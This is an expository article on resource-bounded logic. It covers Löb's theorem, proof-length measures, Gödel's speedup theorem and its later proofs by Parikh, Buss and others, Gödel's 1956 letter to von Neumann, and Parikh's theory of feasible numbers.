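# Resource-Bounded Logic: Proof Length, Speedup Theorems and Bounded Versions of Löb's Theorem

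## Proofs, their lengths, and Löb's theorem

Resource-bounded logic is the study of what a formal theory can prove when proof length or search time is limited. The best-known theorems about the limits of proof, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955, concern whether a sentence has any proof at all, even one too long for anyone to write or check. Since 1936 logicians have asked how long the shortest proof of a theorem must be and how far stronger axioms can shorten it. Later researchers have asked which classical results still hold for a reasoner with limited resources. This research rests on a few definitions and on Löb's short proof.

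### Peano arithmetic and its proofs

A formal theory has a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms written in that language, and rules of inference for deriving formulas from other formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A machine can therefore always check a proof, even though finding one may be hard.

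The standard example is Peano arithmetic, PA for short, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has the symbol 0, a symbol S for "the number after", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the usual logical signs. The number three is SSS0. Seven axioms govern successor, addition and multiplication; two of them are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The other axioms all come from one template, the induction scheme, which yields an axiom for each formula φ(x):

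φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀x φ(x)

If 0 has the property φ, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. This induction scheme produces infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), an instance of x + Sy = S(x + y).
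2. S0 + 0 = S0, an instance of x + 0 = x.
3. S(S0 + 0) = SS0, from line 2 by the laws of equality.
4. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 3.

A fully formal version has a few more lines, because in a strict logical calculus each substitution is a separate step. PA ⊢ φ means that there is such a list ending in φ. The natural numbers satisfy all the axioms, and the rules preserve truth, so whatever PA proves is true.

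### How arithmetic describes proofs

Formulas of PA are about numbers, so for a formula to be about proofs, proofs must be coded as numbers. Gödel found a way to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives small examples in which the symbol 0 has the number 1, the successor symbol 2 and the equals sign 5. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, which is coded as a single number by using its terms as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factoring the number recovers the sequence. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2. This represents a zero followed by a successor symbol, which is the numeral for one in the encyclopedia's notation. The same method codes a list of formulas, and therefore a whole proof. The code of φ is usually written ⌜φ⌝.

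PA can check proofs by calculating with the numbers that code them. The arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) is true exactly when x codes a proof of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers m and n, PA proves Prf(m, n) if it is true and ¬Prf(m, n) if it is false. The sentence □φ is short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), which means that some number codes a proof of φ. It sets no limit on the size of x. The bounded version, □_k φ, also requires the proof to have at most k symbols, and later work on programs that reason about each other depends on this version.

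Most of the theory depends on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. Their standard form goes back to Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), which replaced a clumsier set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939.

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because any proof of φ has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 reflects modus ponens, since a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ is a proof of ψ. D3, by far the hardest to establish, is D1 carried out inside PA, where PA proves that whenever φ has a proof, there is also a proof that φ has one.

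The conditions exclude a provability formula that J. Barkley Rosser devised in 1936, which is true of a sentence when it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. If PA is consistent, Rosser's formula is true of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet PA proves its own "consistency" when Rosser's formula is used to express it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the results below depend on which formula expresses provability.

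One more tool is necessary, the diagonal lemma. For every formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ C(⌜ψ⌝).

Loosely, ψ means that ψ has the property C. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a general version of the construction. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) to the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence that results when the formula's own code replaces x. Let β(x) be the formula C(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). Then ψ is the sentence C(e(⌜β⌝)). By the definition of e, the value of e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. PA can prove that e(⌜β⌝) = ⌜ψ⌝, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to C(⌜ψ⌝). The lemma gives only this provable equivalence, since ψ and C(⌜ψ⌝) are different strings of symbols.

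Gödel applied the lemma to unprovability, which gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. The sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is the false equation 0 = S0, expresses that PA is consistent. Formalising this argument in PA gives PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would then prove G, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts that Gödel stated the theorem at the end of his 1931 paper and only outlined the argument. The first detailed proof appeared in Hilbert and Bernays's 1939 book.

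### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. Gödel's sentence G is instead equivalent to its own unprovability, and the analogy with it gives no hint of the answer. Nor does H look obviously true or false. Löb proved a much more general result, which implies that PA does prove H.

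**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The implication □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ) is called reflection. Every instance of it is true, since PA proves only truths, but by Löb's theorem PA proves an instance only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. The proof assumes PA ⊢ □φ → φ and goes as follows.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ with PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. D1, applied to the left-to-right half of step 1, gives PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
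3. D2 distributes the box: PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
4. D2 distributes it once more: PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
5. D3 gives PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
7. The assumption PA ⊢ □φ → φ turns this into PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
8. By the right-to-left half of step 1, PA ⊢ ψ.
9. D1, applied to step 8, gives PA ⊢ □ψ.
10. Steps 7 and 9 give PA ⊢ φ.

The first six steps hold for any φ, and the assumption is used only at step 7. The argument feels like a trick because of steps 8 to 10, where PA proves ψ and then proves that ψ is provable, which is the antecedent of the implication in step 7.

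Löb pointed out that the same reasoning gives a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true by what B states. This conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. But A can be any sentence. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument goes from □ψ only to □φ, the provability of φ. Reaching φ requires a further premise, which the theorem takes as its hypothesis.

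Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Since PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, PA proves □H → H, and therefore proves H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also derives Gödel's second theorem from Löb's by substituting ⊥ for φ. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency, so if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥. Löb also showed that PA proves a formal version of his theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

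### Counting symbols and counting lines

Two natural measures of a proof are its length and its number of steps. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, treats the whole proof as one string and defines its length as the number of symbols. The number of steps, or lines, is the number of formulas. Krajíček and Pudlák (1988), in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, study how far apart the two measures can be. A proof never has more lines than symbols, but bounding the number of symbols in terms of the number of lines is difficult because a single line can contain an enormous term.

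A three-line proof is enough to see this. The logical calculus that Pudlák (1998) describes in *The Lengths of Proofs* has an axiom scheme ∀x φ(x) → φ(t), where t may be any term. Write N for the numeral of some number n, and prove that n + 0 = n:

1. ∀x(x + 0 = x)
2. ∀x(x + 0 = x) → N + 0 = N
3. N + 0 = N

The proof has three lines for every n. It contains N four times, plus 25 other symbols. In successor notation, the numeral for n consists of n copies of S and a zero, so the proof has 25 + 4(n + 1) symbols. In binary notation, the numeral for one million has 20 digits, so the proof for that number has 25 + 4 × 20 = 105 symbols.

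| n | Lines | Symbols, successor notation | Symbols, binary notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4,029 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 4,000,029 | 105 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 | more than 10¹⁰⁰ | 1,357 |

The choice between counting lines and counting symbols matters for a conjecture of Georg Kreisel's. He conjectured that if, for some fixed k, PA proves each of A(0), A(S0), A(SS0) and so on in at most k lines, then PA proves ∀x A(x). If k limits symbols instead of lines, the condition can never hold, because a finite alphabet yields only finitely many texts of at most k symbols, so only finitely many sentences have proofs that short.

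The number of symbols is the right measure of a proof's length for anyone who has to store the proof or search for it. As Critch points out, calling a proof "only three lines long" is not very descriptive when its first line would not fit on any computer. Unless stated otherwise, length means the number of symbols.

When proof length is measured in symbols, numerals have to be binary or at most a constant factor longer than binary numerals. The sentence □_k φ contains a numeral for k. In successor notation that numeral has k + 1 symbols, so no proof of at most k symbols could contain it. In binary, the numeral for one million has 20 digits. PA has no binary digits, but its terms can represent them with a few symbols per digit. For example, five is SS0 × (SS0 × S0) + S0, or 2 × (2 × 1) + 1.

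### Polynomial, exponential and tower growth

Results about proof length usually describe how the length grows with some number n, and rarely give an exact count. Growth is polynomial if a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds it up to a constant factor. It is exponential if it resembles 2ⁿ. The tower function starts at 2, and each later value is 2 raised to the previous value.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ | Tower function |
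|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 32 | a number of 19,729 digits |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | a number of 31 digits | beyond any physical notation |

A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of its input. The length of a number is again its number of digits. A program that takes a number n with d binary digits and counts from 1 to n needs about 2ᵈ steps, so it runs in exponential time. Theories of arithmetic that are limited to polynomial-time reasoning have to give up the claim that 2ⁿ exists for every n.

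Pudlák requires only one property of every notion of proof, that a polynomial-time computation can tell whether a text proves a given formula. Most changes to the format of a proof lengthen it at most polynomially. In a proof laid out as a tree, for instance, each line may serve as a premise only once, so a lemma needed twice must be proved twice, and naive copying can make the text exponentially longer. Jan Krajíček found a conversion for the usual calculi that carries along the conjunction of all lines proved so far and lengthens the proof only polynomially. We can therefore speak of the length of a shortest proof without settling every detail of the system, as long as polynomial differences do not matter.

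Other changes can make proofs much longer. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed that pure logic does not need the cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma that does not appear in the result. Pudlák shows that no fixed number of iterated exponentials bounds the increase in proof length when the rule is removed. A proof can also have far more symbols than lines, though the exact gap is unclear. For pure logic without function symbols, Krajíček and Pudlák prove that a theorem of m symbols with a proof of k lines has a proof whose number of symbols is at most exponential in m + k. With function symbols, which arithmetic needs, their bound is a stack of exponentials whose height grows with m + k, and they left open whether a fixed height would suffice. Their argument does not cover PA, which has an induction scheme.

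### Nonstandard models

A model of PA is a collection of objects, with a zero, a successor operation, an addition and a multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary numbers form one model. PA does not prove ¬□⊥, by Gödel's second theorem, so one can add □⊥ to the axioms without contradiction. The resulting theory has a model, as every consistent first-order theory does. Some element c of this model satisfies Prf(c, ⌜⊥⌝). It cannot be an ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it does not code a proof of ⊥. So c is larger than every ordinary number, and so is the length of the "proof" it codes. Logicians call such a model nonstandard. Its existence does not show that PA is inconsistent, because c corresponds to no text that anyone could write.

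For a particular k, such as one million, □_k φ has the same truth value in every model of PA, including nonstandard ones. There are only finitely many texts of at most a million symbols, and PA can settle whether each one is a proof of φ. But in a nonstandard model, a claim about all k also covers nonstandard values of k, and an objection to the bounded form of Löb's theorem relies on this.

The same finite search shows that PA proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ and every particular k. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ and hence the implication. If it has none, PA refutes □_k φ by checking all the candidates. Without the limit on length, by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. But the proof by search is far too long to be practical, since an alphabet of 16 symbols gives 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, texts of just 100 symbols. A much shorter proof may exist.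 The derivability conditions, Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem do not help to decide this, because they concern only whether a proof exists, not how long it is.

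## 1936 to 1994: Gödel's speedup theorem

In 1936 Gödel published a two-page note, *Über die Länge von Beweisen* ("On the Length of Proofs"), about how far stronger axioms can shorten the proofs of theorems that weaker axioms already prove. He announced that each step from one order of arithmetic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. He measured a proof's length by its number of lines and gave no argument for the claim. The claim is easier to prove when length is counted in symbols, and logicians proved that version from 1952 on. The first published proof for lines in the usual language of arithmetic came in 1994.

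### The orders of arithmetic

PA is first-order arithmetic, so its variables stand only for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of such sets, and so on. At each order, new axioms guarantee that every formula defines a set, and induction covers all formulas of the larger language.

Second-order arithmetic, unlike PA, can define the set of true sentences of PA's language. It can then prove, by induction on the length of the proof, that every line of a PA proof is true. It therefore proves that PA is consistent, since no PA proof can end in the false equation 0 = S0. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this itself. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic in the same way, and so on for higher orders.

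Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, writes Z₀ for PA, Z₁ for second-order arithmetic and so on. In this notation, the 1936 claim is that no computable function bounds the number of lines in a theorem's shortest Zᵢ proof in terms of the number of lines in its Zᵢ₊₁ proof. For example, there is a theorem of Zᵢ that has a k-line proof in Zᵢ₊₁, for some k, but no proof of 2ᵏ or fewer lines in Zᵢ. The same holds if 2ᵏ is replaced by the tower function or any faster-growing computable function.

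### A theorem with no proof shorter than a googolplex

For symbols, the tools already introduced are enough. Let N be a googolplex, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, or a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G_N with

PA ⊢ G_N ↔ ¬□_N G_N.

Loosely, G_N means "This sentence has no PA proof of N or fewer symbols". G_N should be short, so it cannot contain N as a binary numeral, which would have more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits. But PA can define exponentiation, so G_N can instead use a short formula that defines N as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰.

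Suppose PA had a proof of G_N with at most N symbols. PA proves only truths, so G_N would be true, and there would be no such proof, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, which is what G_N expresses. G_N is therefore true, and any PA proof of it has more than a googolplex of symbols.

PA does prove G_N. The finite search described earlier gives a proof of ¬□_N G_N, and G_N follows by the equivalence. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, the search covers more than 16ᴺ texts, so this proof is much longer than N symbols. Gödel's original sentence G has no proof in PA of any length, whereas G_N has proofs, but all of them are too long for anyone who can write only N symbols.

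Now add the sentence ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent", as a new axiom. A short proof of G_N goes like this.

1. Suppose □_N G_N.
2. Then □G_N, because a proof of at most N symbols is a proof.
3. Also □□_N G_N, because PA can check by calculation that a given text is a proof of G_N with at most N symbols.
4. PA proves □_N G_N → ¬G_N, by the equivalence above. With step 3 this gives □¬G_N.
5. Steps 2 and 4 give □⊥, which contradicts the new axiom.
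6. So ¬□_N G_N, and therefore G_N.

No step requires searching through texts, and N enters only through the formula that defines it. Written out in full, the proof would be long, because step 3 rests on a formal proof in the style of D3. But even a trillion symbols would be far fewer than a googolplex.

PA can also prove □G_N quickly, without the new axiom. If G_N has a proof of at most N symbols, then it is provable. If it has no such proof, PA can verify that by the finite search, and so prove G_N. This argument shows that a proof exists without producing one. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, credits Rohit Parikh with discovering in 1971 that the shortest PA proof of a sentence A can be longer than the shortest PA proof of □A by any primitive recursive margin (the primitive recursive functions include the tower function and many that grow much faster).

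Replacing the googolplex with f(n), where f is any increasing computable function, turns the single example into a speedup theorem. The short proof now has a fixed number of symbols, which depends on f, plus a few more for each digit of n. For large enough n, its total length m is less than n. Every PA proof of the sentence has more than f(n) symbols, and therefore more than f(m). Second-order arithmetic can prove that PA is consistent, which adds a fixed number of symbols, and then use the same argument. This proves Gödel's claim for first- and second-order arithmetic when length is measured in symbols. Buss credits the first proofs for symbols to Andrzej Mostowski in 1952 and to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, and notes that finite consistency statements would also work as examples.

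Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, verified a version of this construction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They measure a proof by its code number, which in their system is roughly 2ⁿ for a text of n characters. Their bound is a function whose value is 16 at 2 and 2²⁵⁶ at 3. At a billion, its value is a stack of a billion 2s with the number one billion as the top exponent. Converting from code numbers to characters removes only one 2 from the stack.

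### Speedup from any unprovable axiom

The consistency of PA is a natural axiom to add, but any sentence σ that PA does not prove also gives a speedup. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved this in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*. Specifically, for every computable function f, there is a theorem of PA whose shortest PA proof has more than f(m) symbols, where m is the length of its shortest proof in PA + σ.

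Suppose this fails for some f, which we may take to be increasing. Then every theorem of PA with a proof of m symbols in PA + σ has a PA proof of at most f(m) symbols. Now take any sentence ψ. The disjunction σ ∨ ψ always has a short proof in PA + σ:

1. σ, the new axiom.
2. σ → (σ ∨ ψ), an axiom of logic.
3. σ ∨ ψ, from lines 1 and 2.

This proof contains σ four times, ψ twice and five other symbols. If σ has 1,000 symbols and ψ has 100, the proof has 4,205 symbols. So if PA proves σ ∨ ψ, it does so with a proof of at most f(4,205) symbols. A computer can calculate f(4,205), check every text up to that length, and so determine whether PA proves σ ∨ ψ. The same procedure works for a ψ of any length.

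But PA proves σ ∨ ψ exactly when PA + ¬σ proves ψ, so the computer could decide, for every sentence ψ, whether PA + ¬σ proves it. However, PA + ¬σ is consistent because PA does not prove σ, and by a theorem that goes back to Alonzo Church, no program can decide what a consistent extension of PA proves. So no such f exists.

The argument assumes only that PA does not prove σ, so σ can be false. For example, the sentence □⊥ asserts that PA is inconsistent, and PA does not refute it, so adding it to PA produces a consistent theory with some false theorems. Adding □⊥ also shortens the proofs of some true theorems of PA beyond every computable bound. Saitou and Noguchi also checked this theorem in Lean, again for code numbers.

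### Counting lines

Gödel himself measured the length of a proof by its number of lines. There are infinitely many k-line proofs, so PA cannot establish that a sentence has no k-line proof by checking them one at a time.

The claim is even false for some axiomatisations of PA. Buss gives an example based on a trick of William Craig's. Take as axioms all sentences A ∧ (K = K), where K is the numeral for the code of a PA proof of A. A program can recognise these axioms by decoding K and checking the proof. The theorems are the same as before, but each now has a proof of a few lines, which derives A from the axiom A ∧ (K = K), because the original proof is encoded in K. Parikh excluded such cases by requiring a schematic system, one with finitely many axiom schemes and rules, such as modus ponens and the induction scheme.

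In 1973 Parikh found a way to deal with infinitely many k-line proofs. For each line of a proof, he recorded only which scheme or rule it comes from and which earlier lines it uses. There are finitely many such outlines with k lines. Given an outline and a formula A(x), the problem is to determine for which n the outline can be filled in with formulas to give a proof of A(n). Parikh used a version of PA in which S is the only function symbol, and relation symbols express addition and multiplication. Every term is then a row of S's followed by 0 or a variable, so fitting the terms together means solving equations like a + b = c, where the unknowns are numbers of S's. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone, can express whether such equations have a solution, and it proves every true sentence in its language.

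Parikh concluded that Kreisel's conjecture holds for his version of PA, meaning that if, for some fixed k, every A(n) has a proof of at most k lines, then the theory proves ∀x A(x). The last step of the proof requires a limited form of reflection. A bound on the number of lines also bounds the logical complexity of the formulas the proof needs, and PA can prove that whatever it proves using formulas of bounded complexity is true. Löb's theorem does not rule out this reflection, since it concerns proofs with no such bound.

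Gödel's claim for the first two orders follows quickly. Let C(n) express that PA has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer lines. Second-order arithmetic proves ∀n C(n), and can then prove each C(n) in a fixed number of further lines. If PA also proved every C(n) within a fixed number of lines, then by Parikh's theorem it would prove ∀n C(n), which states PA's own consistency. Parikh and Krajíček later extended the result to all orders.

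These proofs did not cover the ordinary language of arithmetic, in which + and × are function symbols. Terms can then branch, and Warren Goldfarb showed in 1981 that no algorithm solves the general problem of fitting such terms together. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, returned to self-reference. For each j, he used a sentence φⱼ expressing that φⱼ itself has no Zᵢ proof of j or fewer lines. He put these sentences in a simple form using the theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich, Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, which turns a claim about what a search can find into a claim about whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions.

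By the same reasoning as for G_N, φⱼ is true and every Zᵢ proof of it has more than j lines. Zᵢ proves φⱼ by cases. If φⱼ has a proof of at most j lines, then it has one with formulas of bounded complexity, so φⱼ holds by limited reflection. If φⱼ has no proof of at most j lines, it holds because that is what it expresses. Zᵢ₊₁ can prove that all theorems of Zᵢ are true, derive φⱼ for all j at once, and then get each φⱼ in a fixed number of lines.

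Burel quotes the resulting theorem in *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*. For some k, there is an infinite family of sentences provable in Zᵢ such that Zᵢ₊₁ proves each of them in at most k lines, but no fixed number of lines is enough for all of them in Zᵢ. This is stronger than what Gödel announced, because it means that no function, computable or not, can bound the speedup. If one did, its largest value on the numbers up to k would bound the length of the shortest Zᵢ proof of every sentence in the family. The theorem holds for schematic systems. Buss also allowed all tautologies as axioms and gave a second proof that avoids self-reference.

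For other versions of PA, Kreisel's conjecture is harder to settle. The intuition behind it, according to Cavagnetto's *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, is that a short proof of A(n) for a very large n cannot use everything in the numeral for n, so it should work for other numbers too. Pudlák recounts that Tohru Miyatake proved the conjecture for finite fragments of arithmetic in 1980, and that Matthias Baaz and Pudlák later proved it for a theory with induction only for existential formulas. For full PA with + and ×, the method fails when it has to bound the size of the terms. Cavagnetto lists the conjecture as open, and Pudlák warns that the answer seems quite sensitive to how the axioms of PA are written.

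### Longer proofs in combinatorics

Logicians designed G_N and φⱼ to have long proofs, but Harvey Friedman looked for such statements in ordinary combinatorics. Kruskal's theorem implies that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. In Friedman's finite form, for every k there is an n such that in any sequence of n trees where the i-th tree has at most k + i vertices, some tree embeds in a later one. For a particular k and n, one could check the claim by listing all such sequences.

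Freund's *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016) cites a 1985 result by Smith, from the line of research that Friedman began. The result concerns a sentence that, like instances of the Paris-Harrington principle, asserts only that a number with a checkable property exists. Every proof of this sentence in a certain part of second-order arithmetic, much stronger than PA, has at least as many symbols as a stack of a thousand base-2 exponentials.

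Freund's own theorem is about a principle of Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington. A set of numbers is called large if its size is at least its smallest member, so {3, 7, 20} is large and {4, 7, 20} is not. The principle states that for all k, m and n there is an N such that, however we colour the n-element subsets of {0, …, N − 1} with k colours, some large subset of {0, …, N − 1} with at least m members has all its n-element subsets in one colour. Paris and Harrington proved in 1977 that the principle is true but not provable in PA. Each case with fixed k, m and n is provable even in very weak theories, because some N works and a finite calculation confirms it.

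Freund asked how much induction a reasonably short proof of such a case requires. Let IΣₙ be PA with induction only for formulas that start with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first of them existential. The cases for n-element sets have natural, short proofs in IΣₙ₋₁. But for m = n + 1 and a suitable number of colours, which grows with n, every proof in IΣₙ₋₂ has a code number of at least F(n − 3) once n is large enough, where F eventually outgrows every function PA can prove to be defined everywhere. In IΣₙ₋₃, eight colours are enough to make every proof enormous.

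The proof must be long because the smallest N that works grows about as fast as F. A proof that some N exists yields an upper bound for the smallest such N, and a short proof would yield a bound that is too small. Freund doesn't specify how large "large enough" is, and he concedes that it may be so huge that the result has no practical meaning. Smith's result gives a definite figure but depends on how one formalises the theory, whereas Freund's growth rates hold for any reasonable formalisation.

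### Which proofs get shorter

These theorems show that some theorems have shorter proofs in a stronger theory, but they don't suggest that a typical theorem does. Many theorems cannot get a much shorter proof. Any proof of N + 0 = N must end with that equation, which contains N twice, and the three-line proof given earlier contains N only four times, so when N is long, no new axiom can shorten the proof by much more than half. The sentences that get shorter proofs in the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument are disjunctions with the new axiom as one half. Pudlák named a proof that the four colour theorem has no short proof in standard set theory as an ideal result for the field, and in 1998 he called this a very distant goal.

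Enlarging a theory does not always produce a speedup. Fischer (2014), in *Truth and Speed-Up*, studied adding to PA a new symbol for "true" and an axiom "φ is true if and only if φ" for each arithmetical sentence φ. The new theory shortens proofs of arithmetical theorems at most polynomially, because short arithmetical formulas can replace the new symbol in any given proof. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem does not apply, since these axioms prove no new arithmetical sentences. Adding only set variables may not help either. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes a 2005 result of Caldon and Ignjatović that certain theories with some second-order apparatus do not significantly shorten proofs compared with IΣ₁. A theory can still give a large speedup without proving anything new in the original language, as set theory with classes does over ordinary ZF set theory.

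Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, examined theories too weak for Gödel's argument. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so a computable function bounds the length of its proofs. They compared two sets of axioms for it that prove the same theorems. One has full induction, while the other replaces induction with an axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to p − 1 on division by p.

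The test sentences assert that division with remainder works for every divisor up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. With induction, proof length grows polynomially in n. Without induction, any proof must use the axiom for some prime near the top of that range. This is because, for each prime p, some nonstandard model satisfies the axioms for all smaller primes but not the axiom for p. The axiom for a prime lists all the possible remainders one by one, so large primes have long axioms. At n = 5 the divisors go up to 2³², and the proof needs an axiom with more than 2³¹ symbols, about two billion. At n = 6 it needs one with more than 2⁶³ symbols, about nine quintillion.

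The speedup is therefore at least double exponential, and Pakhomov and Daoud prove that it is at most triple exponential. They also found a double exponential speedup for the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. These results break a pattern that they describe in their conference abstract, *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*. Among theories that can express ordinary arithmetic, logicians had seen only polynomial differences in proof length or differences at least as large as the tower function.

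### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel raised the problem of finding short proofs in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces in translation. He described a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. He asked how fast the running time of the best possible machine must grow with n.

Trying every text takes exponential time. With 16 symbols, there are about 10¹²⁰⁴ texts of length 1,000. Gödel thought it quite possible that the best machine would need only about n or n² steps, up to a constant factor, and n² is a million when n is 1,000. He wrote that this would have "consequences of the greatest importance". For a yes-or-no question, a mathematician could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. The machine could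 take over all the work on such questions except choosing axioms, even though Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no machine can decide provability when proof length is unlimited.

In the letter, Gödel anticipated the question of whether P equals NP, which is still open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Checking a proof of n symbols takes polynomial time, and Gödel's problem is among the hardest in NP, so if a machine as fast as he imagined existed, P would equal NP.

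Gödel also stated that the machine needs at least some constant multiple of n steps. Buss proved this in 1995 with a formula that resembles G_N. The formula expresses that a given machine does not accept that formula within a certain number of steps. Buss doubts that a fast machine exists, because discovering mathematical truths is hard even for people and computers working together, and some of the hard questions take the form "does this have a proof of n symbols?" for a moderate n. This is an argument from experience. The proved lower bound is only proportional to n, while exhaustive search takes exponential time.

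## From 1959: feasible numbers and contradictions too long to write

In speedup theorems, a googolplex is a number like any other, although nobody could count to it. Call a number feasible if someone could count to it in practice. Zero is feasible. If n is feasible, so is n + 1, because counting to it takes only one more step. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is not feasible, since it exceeds the number of electrons in the universe. All three claims are plausible, but by ordinary induction the first two imply that every number is feasible, contradicting the third.

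Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, a Russian logician, took this as a reason to doubt the usual conception of the numbers. In his 1959 *Analysis of Potential Feasibility*, quoted in Sazonov's *On Feasible Numbers* (1995), he asked how far we can go when we count "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on", and answered "Up to exhaustion!" His position, known as ultrafinitism or strict finitism, accepts only constructions that people can carry out in practice. He proposed sets of feasible numbers that contain the successor of each member and yet stay below some bound, such as 10¹². Carbone's *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (1999) describes the idea as an abstract form of the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but if we keep removing grains, eventually no heap remains.

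Paul Bernays had raised a related doubt in 1935 about the number 67 to the power 257⁷²⁹. In ordinary mathematics this number has a decimal numeral, but writing down just the count of that numeral's digits would take 1,758 digits. Rohit Parikh opened *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) with Bernays's question of what it means to claim that such a numeral exists. The paper also introduced the first theory of bounded arithmetic and a formal theory of feasible numbers.

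### Parikh's almost consistent theory

Parikh added to PA a new predicate F(x), read as "x is feasible", with these axioms:

- F(0)
- F(x) → F(Sx)
- F(x) ∧ F(y) → F(x + y)
- F(x) ∧ F(y) → F(x × y)
- F(x) ∧ y < x → F(y)
- ¬F(θ), where θ is a term for one enormous number

In Sazonov's account, θ is the value of the tower function at 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The induction scheme does not apply to formulas containing F, because otherwise the first two axioms would immediately give ∀x F(x).

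The theory is still inconsistent. PA proves that θ equals some numeral SS…S0, and applying the second axiom once for each S leads from F(0) to F(θ). But that proof is far too long to write, and according to Buss, Parikh called such theories "almost consistent". Parikh proved that if a sentence B does not contain F, and the theory has a proof of B that is short enough relative to θ, then PA proves B. So a short proof in this theory can establish only true statements of arithmetic.

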